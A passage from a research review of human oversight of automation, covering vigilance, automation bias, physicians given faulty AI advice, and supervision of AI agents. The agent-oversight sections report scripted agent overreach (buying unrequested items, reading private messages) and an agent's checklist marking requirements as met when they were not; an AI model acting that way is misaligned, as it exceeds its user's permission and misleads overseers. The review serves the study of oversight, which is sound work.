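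Training with frequent signals seems to have a lasting benefit. Several studies in *Vigilance and Target Detection* trained one group with frequent signals and another with rare ones. The first group did better in the later test, whether signals in that test were frequent or rare. An office could apply this by giving reviewers practice sessions with many planted errors.

### Failing to notice that the automation has failed

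In the early 1990s, Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues, unlike Mackworth, gave participants a machine to do the monitoring. They measured how well participants noticed when the machine stopped monitoring.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested 24 adults on a simple flight simulation with three tasks. The participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and switched pumps on and off to keep the fuel tanks at the right level. A computer handled the third task, watching four gauges and correcting any that drifted out of range. Such malfunctions occurred 16 times every ten minutes. When the computer caught one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

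For half of the participants, the computer caught the same number of malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the others, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. Both groups began by catching about the same share of the malfunctions the computer missed, but a gap opened after the first ten minutes and grew. Participants whose computer varied were soon catching more than 80 percent of these malfunctions, while the rate for those whose computer was consistent stayed low. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers turned off the computer's monitoring. The group with the consistent computer then improved but never caught up.

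*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments of this kind, with 40 people in all. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. It disappeared when the gauges were the only task, and people then detected failures very efficiently however reliable the computer was. So the participants could see the failures, but missed them when something else needed their attention.

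The researchers in the 1992 experiment predicted that people would monitor a consistent machine less well because they would form an early view of it and stop revising it. They were somewhat surprised, though, that the level of reliability made no difference. People whose computer missed 7 malfunctions in every block were no better at catching them than people whose computer missed 2. However, each of these groups had only about six people, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

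Whether the participants were complacent is also debatable. The researchers told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel while also supervising the computer. They did not say how much a missed malfunction mattered, and the simulation corrected each one after ten seconds. A participant who neglected the gauges under those instructions may have divided her attention sensibly. The experiments show that people monitor poorly when a machine's reliability is constant and they have other tasks, but not how much monitoring would have been right.

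### Silent aids and false prompts

In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether an aid makes people miss things they would otherwise have seen. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives the details. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They tracked a target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their plane passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone.

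Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding to them. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave a false instruction on another 6.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events on which the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
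| False instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students without the aid noticed almost everything that the aided students missed, so the difficulty of the task alone does not explain the omissions. The commission errors are more striking, because the aided students could have detected each false instruction by glancing at a gauge. Only one aided student followed none of the false instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

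On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. Those who said that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. However, they answered this question after the flights, so some may have given this answer to explain their mistakes.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reported the two error rates and said that they should set off alarm bells about cockpit design. It did not mention that the students with the aid did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. They would still have been better off without the aid if the events on which it failed mattered more than about twice as much as the rest. That could easily be the case for an aid that is good at announcing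 map markers but bad at announcing engine fires.

Professional pilots make these errors too. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system gave a false alarm of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine, though they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

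Mosier, Skitka, Heers and colleagues also found that professional pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This matters for anyone who investigates a bad decision by asking the person why she made it, because a pilot may sincerely report that she checked the other signs of fire and found them, even if they were absent.

### Taking over after a failure

An operator who notices a failure must then do the job herself. Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions, and then made the system fail. People who had been working with the automation took longer to decide what to do, and the delay was associated with poor situation awareness. The loss was smaller when they had kept more control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that automation turns people from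 active into passive processors of information. A navigator who watches a computer choose each turn can follow along without working out where she is, which she would have to do if she were choosing the turns herself.

In a meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues found the trade-off known as the lumberjack effect, in which more automation helps until the machine fails. They ranked the degrees of automation within each experiment and checked whether the results rose or fell as automation increased.

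Jamieson and Skraaning supported their objection with results from the four experiments that did not rely on students and from an experiment of their own.

| Participants | Routine performance as automation increased | Performance after a failure | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel outside their own specialism | Worse | – | No change |
| Military personnel in futuristic scenarios | No change | – | No change |
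| Air traffic controllers | No change | No change | No change |
| Airline pilots in a full simulator | Better | – | – |
| Licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator | No change | – | Better |

The nuclear operators' situation awareness improved with more automation, which is the opposite of what Endsley and Kiris would lead one to expect. The results in the table give designers little reason to rely on a general rule. But only the experiment with air traffic controllers has a result for performance after a failure, so the five studies barely test the half of the trade-off that matters most for safety. "No change" is also weak evidence, because it means only that the differences were not statistically significant, which is common in small experiments.

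The trade-off is well supported for simple laboratory tasks, but there is little evidence for or against it among trained crews. An operator who has run a plant for years may keep track of it in ways that a student with ten minutes of practice cannot. She may also have colleagues in the control room and procedures to follow when something breaks.

### Which remedies worked

Bainbridge suggested that operators should regularly run the plant by hand. Switching back and forth might itself do harm, however, so Parasuraman and colleagues tested this with another 24 young adults. Most of them did a task by hand for ten minutes, left it to the computer for ten, and took it back for ten, four times over. They performed about as well after taking the task back as they had before handing it over. This suggests that frequent switching does little harm, but ten minutes is too short to lose a skill, so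 the experiment doesn't show how well an operator would take over after six months.

In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people take back the automated gauge task for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. When the computer took over again, these people caught significantly more of its failures than people who had never done the task themselves. This is the best experimental support for Bainbridge's advice. The benefit lasted for the rest of the experiment, but the study could not show how often an operator would need to repeat the exercise at work.

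Experiencing failures can also help. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008) that people who met wrong advice during training checked the aid more carefully later, though still not always enough. Warning people is less effective. Skitka tried several instructions on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Those given the usual instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the 6 false prompts. Students told that they must verify every prompt followed 3.31, and those also taught about omission and commission errors followed 2.59, or 43 percent. Only the last group did significantly better. None of the instructions reduced omissions.

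Adding the word "Verify" to every prompt had no effect. Adding a second person also had no effect, which is more surprising because two people have two chances to spot a mistake. But the "co-pilots" in this experiment also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and they sat at the same display as the pilots and saw the same prompts. The AI Act requires a different arrangement, in which two people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification. This experiment gives no reason to think that arrangement would fail, but it does suggest that it is important for the two people to confirm the match separately.

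Another popular idea is to make people feel accountable for their performance. Mosier and colleagues tried this with some pilots, and it made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more inclined to feel accountable. Telling a reviewer that her name is on the decision may therefore not make her read the file more closely.

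Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, explored another approach, in which the person and the computer share a task at an intermediate level of automation so that the person stays involved. This approach follows from the finding that people lose less awareness when they keep more control. However, it depends on the level of automation predicting performance, which Jamieson and Skraaning doubt for complex work.

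Researchers recommend far more remedies than they have tested this carefully. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) sorts the recommendations in influential studies of automation into six groups. About 70 percent or more of the studies recommended supporting supervisors' thinking or making better use of their surroundings. Around half recommended training and selection, or reducing the time people spend supervising. Fewer than about 5 percent recommended avoiding the supervisory role. These percentages count recommendations and don't measure how well the remedies work.

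Carmakers have mostly chosen to react after the driver's attention has lapsed. Cabrall and colleagues used owners' videos to time the warnings in Tesla cars of about 2017. The car first displayed a message to hold the steering wheel, and two seconds later the display began to pulse. The car beeped after 15 seconds and again after 25, then began to slow down after 30. Most manufacturers judged attention from the steering wheel or the car's position in its lane, and only Cadillac used a camera facing the driver. A hand on the wheel is easy to detect, but it doesn't show that the driver is paying attention. Similarly, an office that checks whether its reviewers have scrolled to the end of each file can't tell from this whether they paid attention to what was in it.

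### What carries over to reviewers

The findings on rare targets are the easiest to apply to human review of algorithmic outputs. A reviewer who checks 200 risk scores, four of them wrong, is searching for something rare, and the explanation for the findings doesn't depend on whether the target is a knife or a blip. Like the watchers in vigilance experiments, she may also raise her criterion for calling a score wrong as she learns that the software is usually right.

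Vigilance experiments are a weaker guide to how the length of a caseworker's day affects her reviewing. Mackworth's participants could not pause the clock they were watching, whereas a caseworker can usually take a break between files. If her manager sets a fast pace, her work starts to resemble the tasks with rapid background events, in which people detect fewer signals. A hospital nurse who signs 200 triage categories in an hour works at such a pace.

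Participants in these experiments missed failures when they had other work to do. Parasuraman's participants monitored well when monitoring was their only task, so a reviewer with no other duties may miss fewer errors than one who reviews between phone calls. This comparison is only suggestive, because reviewing a file takes thought, unlike spotting a drifting gauge.

Skitka's test with false prompts most closely resembles a reviewer's job. The students had a recommendation and the evidence to check it, yet most of them followed most of the false recommendations. They were novices working for little more than an hour, but the engine-fire experiment shows that professional training does not remove the problem. The students' aid was also wrong or silent on 12 percent of events. A reviewer whose software is wrong once in a thousand cases gets far fewer reminders to check it, and an hour-long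 experiment cannot show how ten years of using such software affects her habits.

The findings on takeover matter least to the caseworker, who has no ongoing process to take over. Someone supervising an AI agent has more use for them, because she may have to take over halfway through a long task without having followed the earlier steps.

The largest difference is how easy the errors were to recognise. In the cockpit simulation, a false instruction contradicted a gauge that the researchers had guaranteed to be correct. A caseworker who doubts a score of 17 out of 20 can check it only against a thick file, some of it out of date, and the opinions of two colleagues who might disagree about what the file means. If she accepts a wrong score, she may have deferred to the software, or she may have weighed the evidence carefully and found it inconclusive. The students' errors were not ambiguous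 in this way, because the right answer was on the screen.

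## Experiments on people reviewing algorithmic outputs

When a reviewer accepts a wrong output, she may have deferred to the machine, run out of time, or misjudged the evidence herself. An experiment can separate these causes by giving people cases with known answers and changing only the advice or only the workload. Nearly all experiments so far have changed the advice, so they provide much more evidence about deference than about overload.

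### A machine that gradually failed

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians would notice if a hospital's software for detecting heart murmurs started to fail after working well for months. They recruited 48 participants between October 2023 and May 2024: 18 final-year medical students, 19 physicians in specialist training and 11 experienced physicians.

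Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each one as normal or abnormal, with the help of an AI's recommendation. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations by hand to control the errors. The AI was right about 9 of the first 10 sounds, 6 of the next 10, 5 of the next 10, and none of the last 10. As a further clue that something was wrong, the picture of the sound wave for each of the last 10 sounds came from a different recording.

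Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each sound. The other half first classified the sound themselves, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Their first answers, made without help, did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks.

With the AI's recommendations, average accuracy across both groups fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the other three blocks, they rejected some of the bad advice and did better than the AI, but worse than the unassisted first answers.

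There were only two possible answers, so participants in the last block could be right only by disagreeing with the AI. The 58 percent is therefore also the hit rate, and participants accepted the other 42 percent of the wrong recommendations. In the first block they made the opposite mistake and rejected correct recommendations. They misclassified an average of 1.9 sounds out of ten, although the AI was wrong about only one, so they must have rejected at least 9 percent of its correct recommendations.

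After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

Simple arithmetic helps explain why so few people noticed the earlier decline. Suppose a physician classifies 80 percent of sounds correctly on her own, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. She will disagree with the AI on about 2.6 of every ten sounds when it is 90 percent accurate, and on 4.4 when its accuracy falls to 60 percent. She could easily attribute two more disagreements to a run of difficult patients. A hospital that pooled 480 cases would see disagreements rise from about 125 to 211, an increase that is hard to attribute to chance. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers may be better able than individual physicians to detect such failures.

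This arithmetic doesn't justify the errors in the last block, where the same physician would disagree with the AI eight times in ten. Schlicker and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the mismatched pictures from that of the wrong advice. But the participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer were given the same mismatched pictures and sounds, and their accuracy held up. The mismatch alone therefore probably did not make the sounds much harder to classify.

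The experiment compressed a failure that might take months into 40 recordings, and the participants had no patient to examine. A real failure might be subtler or come and go. But participants could replay each sound as often as they liked, which a busy physician may not have time to do.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can rely on advice, for example by having them reach their own view before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to swap ingredients in meals to reduce the carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, ask for the suggestion, or wait for it. Cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that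 helped most.

Judging the heart sounds before seeing the AI's answer did not help participants. In the last block, those who judged first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups. However, chance could have produced the gap in the last block, because scores varied so much within each group that the gap is less than twice its standard error. The experiment does not support judging first, and it provides only weak evidence that doing so is harmful.

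The two studies' results may differ because of what participants had to do without cognitive forcing. Someone choosing ingredients could accept a suggestion while barely looking at the meal. In the heart-sound study, both groups had to listen to a recording and classify it, so having to answer first may have prompted little extra thought.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest self-doubt as another explanation. Participants who judged first became less confident in their first answers as the experiment went on, although those answers were no less accurate. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. If a physician believes the AI is 96 percent accurate and it keeps disagreeing with her, she may conclude that she is the one making mistakes. Judging first makes it obvious that they disagree, but not who is right.

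Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research that suggests the opposite. Clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view were more likely to defer to it, especially when it came with a language model's explanation. Whether people should see the suggestion before or after forming their own view may depend on the task and on their confidence in their own answers.

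Judging first may still help reviewers keep their skills, as Mitchell and colleagues hoped, but the heart-sound study suggests that an office should not rely on it to protect people from a failing system.

### Earlier experiments with wrong medical advice

The heart-sound study followed several in which researchers deliberately gave physicians bad advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice led to worse diagnoses whichever label it carried. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* concludes that physicians could not effectively filter out inaccurate advice. Some apparent deference to machines may therefore be deference to advice in general.

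In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment with 27 radiologists, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting categories to them. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 images, to establish the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

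| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated most of the images wrongly when the suggestion was wrong. The table does not show how often they followed the wrong suggestion, because a radiologist could reject it and then choose another wrong category. It also compares wrong suggestions with right ones, which may have raised accuracy in the first column, so wrong suggestions may have lowered accuracy by less than the gap between the columns.

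The mammogram study, like the heart-sound study, used a fictitious AI product. The results are easier to interpret because the researchers knew exactly when the advice was wrong, but neither study measured the performance of a real tool. The mammogram advice was wrong on 12 of 40 images, which is a high error rate, and a real tool's errors might be easier or harder to recognise than invented ones.

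### When two are worse than one

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. People can still do better with AI than without it, even when the pair does worse than the AI alone. For example, if a physician is right 80 percent of the time, the AI 90 percent and the two together 85 percent, the AI has improved the physician's accuracy, but she has replaced some of its correct answers with wrong ones.

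Combining people with AI tended to produce losses in decision tasks and did better in tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image. The combination tended to produce a gain when people were better than the AI and a loss when the AI was better. One plausible reason is that people who are better at a task than the AI can also tell when to ignore its output.

The first block of the heart-sound study fits this pattern, because the AI was better than the participants and they changed some of its correct answers to wrong ones. The later blocks do not fit, because the participants were better than the AI on their own, yet its advice made them worse. They had just worked with a fairly good version of the system and knew its advertised accuracy. Few of them realised that it had become worse than they were. A person who is better than the machine can benefit from it only if she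 can tell which cases it gets wrong.

Experts who are more accurate than the software can still make worse decisions with it than without it, which matters for an office that wants to justify human review by its reviewers' skill. Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight could count as successful by either of two standards. The first is that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and the second is that they do no worse than the person alone. The participants failed the first standard while the AI was reliable and the second after the AI became less reliable.

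### Unfair recommendations

A recommendation can also be wrong because it treats a group of people unfairly. To test whether human oversight prevents this, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions. Participants received recommendations from either an AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair.

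Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI's recommendations as the fair AI's, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI were less biased by gender, but participants' own prejudices still affected them. In interviews afterwards, participants said that they put their company's interests before fairness. The interviews also suggested that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

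Discrimination, like other faults spread across many files, is hard to see when reviewing one case at a time. Giving loan officers more time for each file would not solve this, and neither would telling them to trust their judgment more, since their own decisions may be biased.

### Approving an agent's plan or its steps

Someone who supervises an AI agent can approve its plan before it starts, approve each step, or set rules in advance. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that approving a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of an action. For example, after a user approves a plan to book a train on Friday, the agent might enter the wrong Friday.

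He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, varied how much 248 people took part in planning and carrying out six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card, with an agent working in a simulation. Taking part helped people repair poor plans and fix mistakes during the tasks, but it did not teach them when to trust the result. Plausible plans led them to trust the agent when it was wrong. Taking part also took a lot of mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks their changes made the plan worse.

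Other experiments suggest that plan approval works mainly by preventing problems. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's success in stopping visible problematic actions to the same extent. Approving a plan may therefore help set limits, but the user still has to notice when something goes wrong.

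Checking an agent's work during a task can save time. Someone who notices a wrong date at the third step, for example, does not have to redo the next ten. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming the agent's actions at intermediate steps reduced completion time by 13.54 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred it.

Stopping an agent can also leave a task unfinished. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested agents on web pages with manipulative designs, such as terms hidden below the visible part of the page. Human supervisors avoided more of these manipulations, but often by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live web page, and they often missed actions because the page changed so quickly.

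### Standing rules and repeated prompts

A user who finds it tedious to approve every step could instead decide in advance what the agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 scripted actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages without being asked.

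One group approved or denied every action. In another, a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, screened the actions first and forwarded 10 to the participants, including all 7 cases of overreach. The last group wrote rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each category, they could tell the agent to go ahead, ask, or never do it.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Standing rules |
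|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Only 15 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead were approved automatically. All three groups felt similarly in control.

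The 67 percent approval rate may partly reflect who saw the prompts. More cautious people chose "never" and blocked those actions in advance, so the remaining prompts went to more lenient people. But that difference in who answered cannot explain the lower total for blocked overreach, because the total includes everything the "never" rules stopped.

Some of the overreach was also harmless. Nearly everyone allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, which a real user might welcome. Excluding that action lowers the approval rates to 32, 40 and 61 percent but leaves the groups in the same order. Yan assigned the later recruits only to the standing-rules group. The difference between that group and the one with model screening was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The evidence for a difference between the standing-rules group and the group that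 approved every action is stronger.

Rules may save more time over a longer period, because the user writes them only once. They would also protect people better if "never" were easier to choose. But a user may reasonably want her agent to pay for a taxi but not a lounge pass, and a rule about spending would treat both the same way. "Ask" is a sensible choice for her, though she still has to make the same decision as before she wrote the rule.

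### Explanations and the amount shown

A common suggestion is to show reviewers how the machine reached its answer. According to He and colleagues, explanations have reduced over-reliance in some studies and under-reliance in others, with little consistency between settings. Deciding what to show them is harder with agents, because a full account of an agent's work can run to dozens of steps.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of Magentic-UI, a research system in which an agent uses a web browser while a person watches and can take over. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants used the agent for tasks such as working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task ended with a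 wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only half of those participants noticed.

The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's work, using recorded runs with the model GPT-4o. Participants saw a flowchart of the steps, a written answer with linked evidence, or a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. They recognised wrong answers as wrong 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked evidence and 65 percent with the checklist. The checklist also took the longest, about nine minutes for a wrong answer. Each format came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

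People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. For example, an agent might look up ticket prices, count the family members and multiply the two. That process is sensible, but the answer is wrong if the agent used the wrong price. A flowchart makes it easy to overlook the wrong price while seeing that the process is sensible.

In the final study, the researchers built the checklist into a fuller display and compared that display with one modelled on the existing interface, using runs with GPT-5.

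| | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of all answers | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when they missed a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer correct answers. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, but rejected two correct answers with the existing display and none with the new one. The new display helped people work faster but also made them more confident about the errors they missed. These differences are uncertain because there were so few participants, but they give no reason to think that a clearer display alone makes people better at catching errors.

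The checklist showed a green tick beside a requirement even when the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. A reviewer who relies on the ticks is therefore partly checking the agent's work against the agent's own account of it.

### Errors with and without a warning

*Looks Fine to Me* also includes an experiment in which 36 people with at least basic programming skills supervised a coding agent. The agent wrote one function at a time. The code was either correct, had an error that made an automatic check fail, or had a silent error that passed the check. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

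Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39 percent. The rate ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another, so the overall figure depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, but experience with AI agents made no significant difference.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a silent error. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix one, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. Participants who fixed one silent error and missed another generally said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed. A manager might learn more by asking reviewers how closely they checked an output than by asking whether they are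 sure it is right.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the error after finding it, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have revealed the missed errors. Participants also spent a larger share of their time without typing when they fixed the error, probably because they were reading or thinking.

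Participants seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence for how often to remind reviewers that the machine can fail. If the effect is real, an occasional planted error would keep a reviewer alert for only a short time.

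### Separating deference from overload

Reviewers may accept a wrong output because they defer to the algorithm or because they are overloaded. Reviewers who defer need a reason to trust their own judgement or better evidence about when the algorithm fails, while overloaded reviewers need fewer cases or more time. Researchers can test for deference by varying whether the advice is right while keeping the workload the same, but to test for overload they have to vary the time or the number of cases.

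| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Did the number of items or amount of information vary? | Did the time limit vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues | Correctness of advice, and when people saw it | No | No |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correctness of advice | No | No |
| Joint Research Centre | Fairness of advice | No | No |
| Yan | Who decides, and when | Yes, 10 to 18 prompts | No |
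| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study | How the display presents the agent's work | Yes, amount of guidance | No |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | Whether there was an error, and whether a check revealed it | No | No |

The heart-sound study provides the clearest evidence of deference. Participants could replay each recording, and some answered on their own before receiving the advice. This group's accuracy then fell below that of their first answers because of the advice, not a lack of time.

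Yan's results offer a small test of the effect of workload. People who approved every action saw 18 prompts, 7 of which were overreach. Another group saw only 10 prompts, including the same 7, because a model had screened the actions first, but they blocked no more of the overreach. This may be because 18 prompts in a few minutes are not enough to overload anyone. The people who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each, and nothing in the experiment forced them to hurry.

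None of the experiments in the table would show how a caseworker performs when she has 90 referrals to review before five o'clock. Time pressure might make her miss errors she would otherwise find, and it might also make her defer to the software's score more often, since accepting it is the quickest way to finish. A researcher could test both effects by giving some caseworkers two minutes per file and others ten, and showing the score to half of each group. If wrong scores caused more additional mistakes in the two-minute group than in the ten-minute group, each compared with caseworkers given the same time but no score, then time pressure would be increasing deference. If caseworkers in the two-minute group missed just as many problems without a score as with one, the office would need more staff or fewer files, and warnings about automation bias would do little good.

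## Records from systems in use

Many jobs give reviewers too much to do, which few experiments have done. Hospitals, courts and software companies log the warnings that staff dismiss and the recommendations they override. Some of these logs cover hundreds of thousands of decisions made under ordinary pressure. Unlike an experiment, a log rarely contains the right answer. Researchers have to find a substitute, and the reliability of their results depends mostly on how good it is.

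### Drug alerts

When a doctor enters a prescription, the computer may warn her that the drug could interact with another the patient takes, or that the patient is allergic to it. She can change the prescription or override the alert.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied 112 clinicians at a network of primary-care clinics in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013. The computer issued 326,203 interaction and allergy alerts, and the clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of them. It also issued 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and the median clinician accepted 19 percent of these. There were too many alerts for the researchers to check which ones deserved a response.

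Doctors elsewhere have accepted a far larger share of alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug interaction alerts at primary-care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where clinicians accepted 40 percent. Those practices had tried to remove clinically unimportant warnings from the system, which may explain much of the difference.

The Harvard researchers examined 496 overrides, eight from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, because an override rate doesn't measure whether the overrides were justified. They judged 68 percent appropriate. Some of the rest involved drug combinations that could damage the heart or cause a sharp fall in blood pressure. The appropriate share might be different for a typical clinician, since the sample came only from the heaviest overriders.

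The alerts themselves can be mostly irrelevant. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, researchers read the medical records behind 382 alerts and judged only 28 of them, or 7.3 percent, clinically relevant. They had picked 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the figure is probably too low for the whole system. In this sample, a physician who dismissed every alert without reading it would have been right 93 percent of the time but would have missed all 28 relevant alerts.

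### What changes how many alerts people accept

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for "alert fatigue". If overload causes it, clinicians should accept a smaller share of alerts when they get more of them. If growing used to alerts causes it, clinicians should accept a new alert often at first and less often as the months pass.

The reminders fit the first explanation. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept any given one. If a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20 percent of them, one who gets four would accept 14 percent. That is 0.60 and 0.56 accepted reminders per visit, so the fourth reminder would not increase the number accepted. Acceptance was also 10 percent lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient was five percentage points higher. Acceptance of the drug alerts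 was already too close to zero to show a clear effect of this kind.

Clinicians who saw more patients in a year were no less likely to accept alerts. This may not be evidence against overload, because a clinician who works one day a week sees few patients in a year but may still be very busy on that day. The study also compared different clinicians rather than the same clinician on quiet and busy days. Sicker patients set off more reminders and leave less time to deal with them, so the number of reminders may not fully explain whether clinicians accept them.

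The evidence that clinicians grow used to alerts was weaker. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders was expected to peak early and then decline, but it did not. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did decline, from about 50 percent to about 35 percent over 36 weeks.

Acceptance can also stay high for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes affect how the body processes certain common painkillers. Doctors accepted 63 percent overall, and between 60 and 66 percent in every year from 2020 to 2024. Acceptance varied much more with the patient's history than from year to year. Doctors accepted 40 percent of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and,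 by subtraction, 96 percent for everyone else. They may have known that the earlier users had tolerated the drug, which the alert did not take into account, or they may have renewed old prescriptions out of habit, and the log would look the same in either case.

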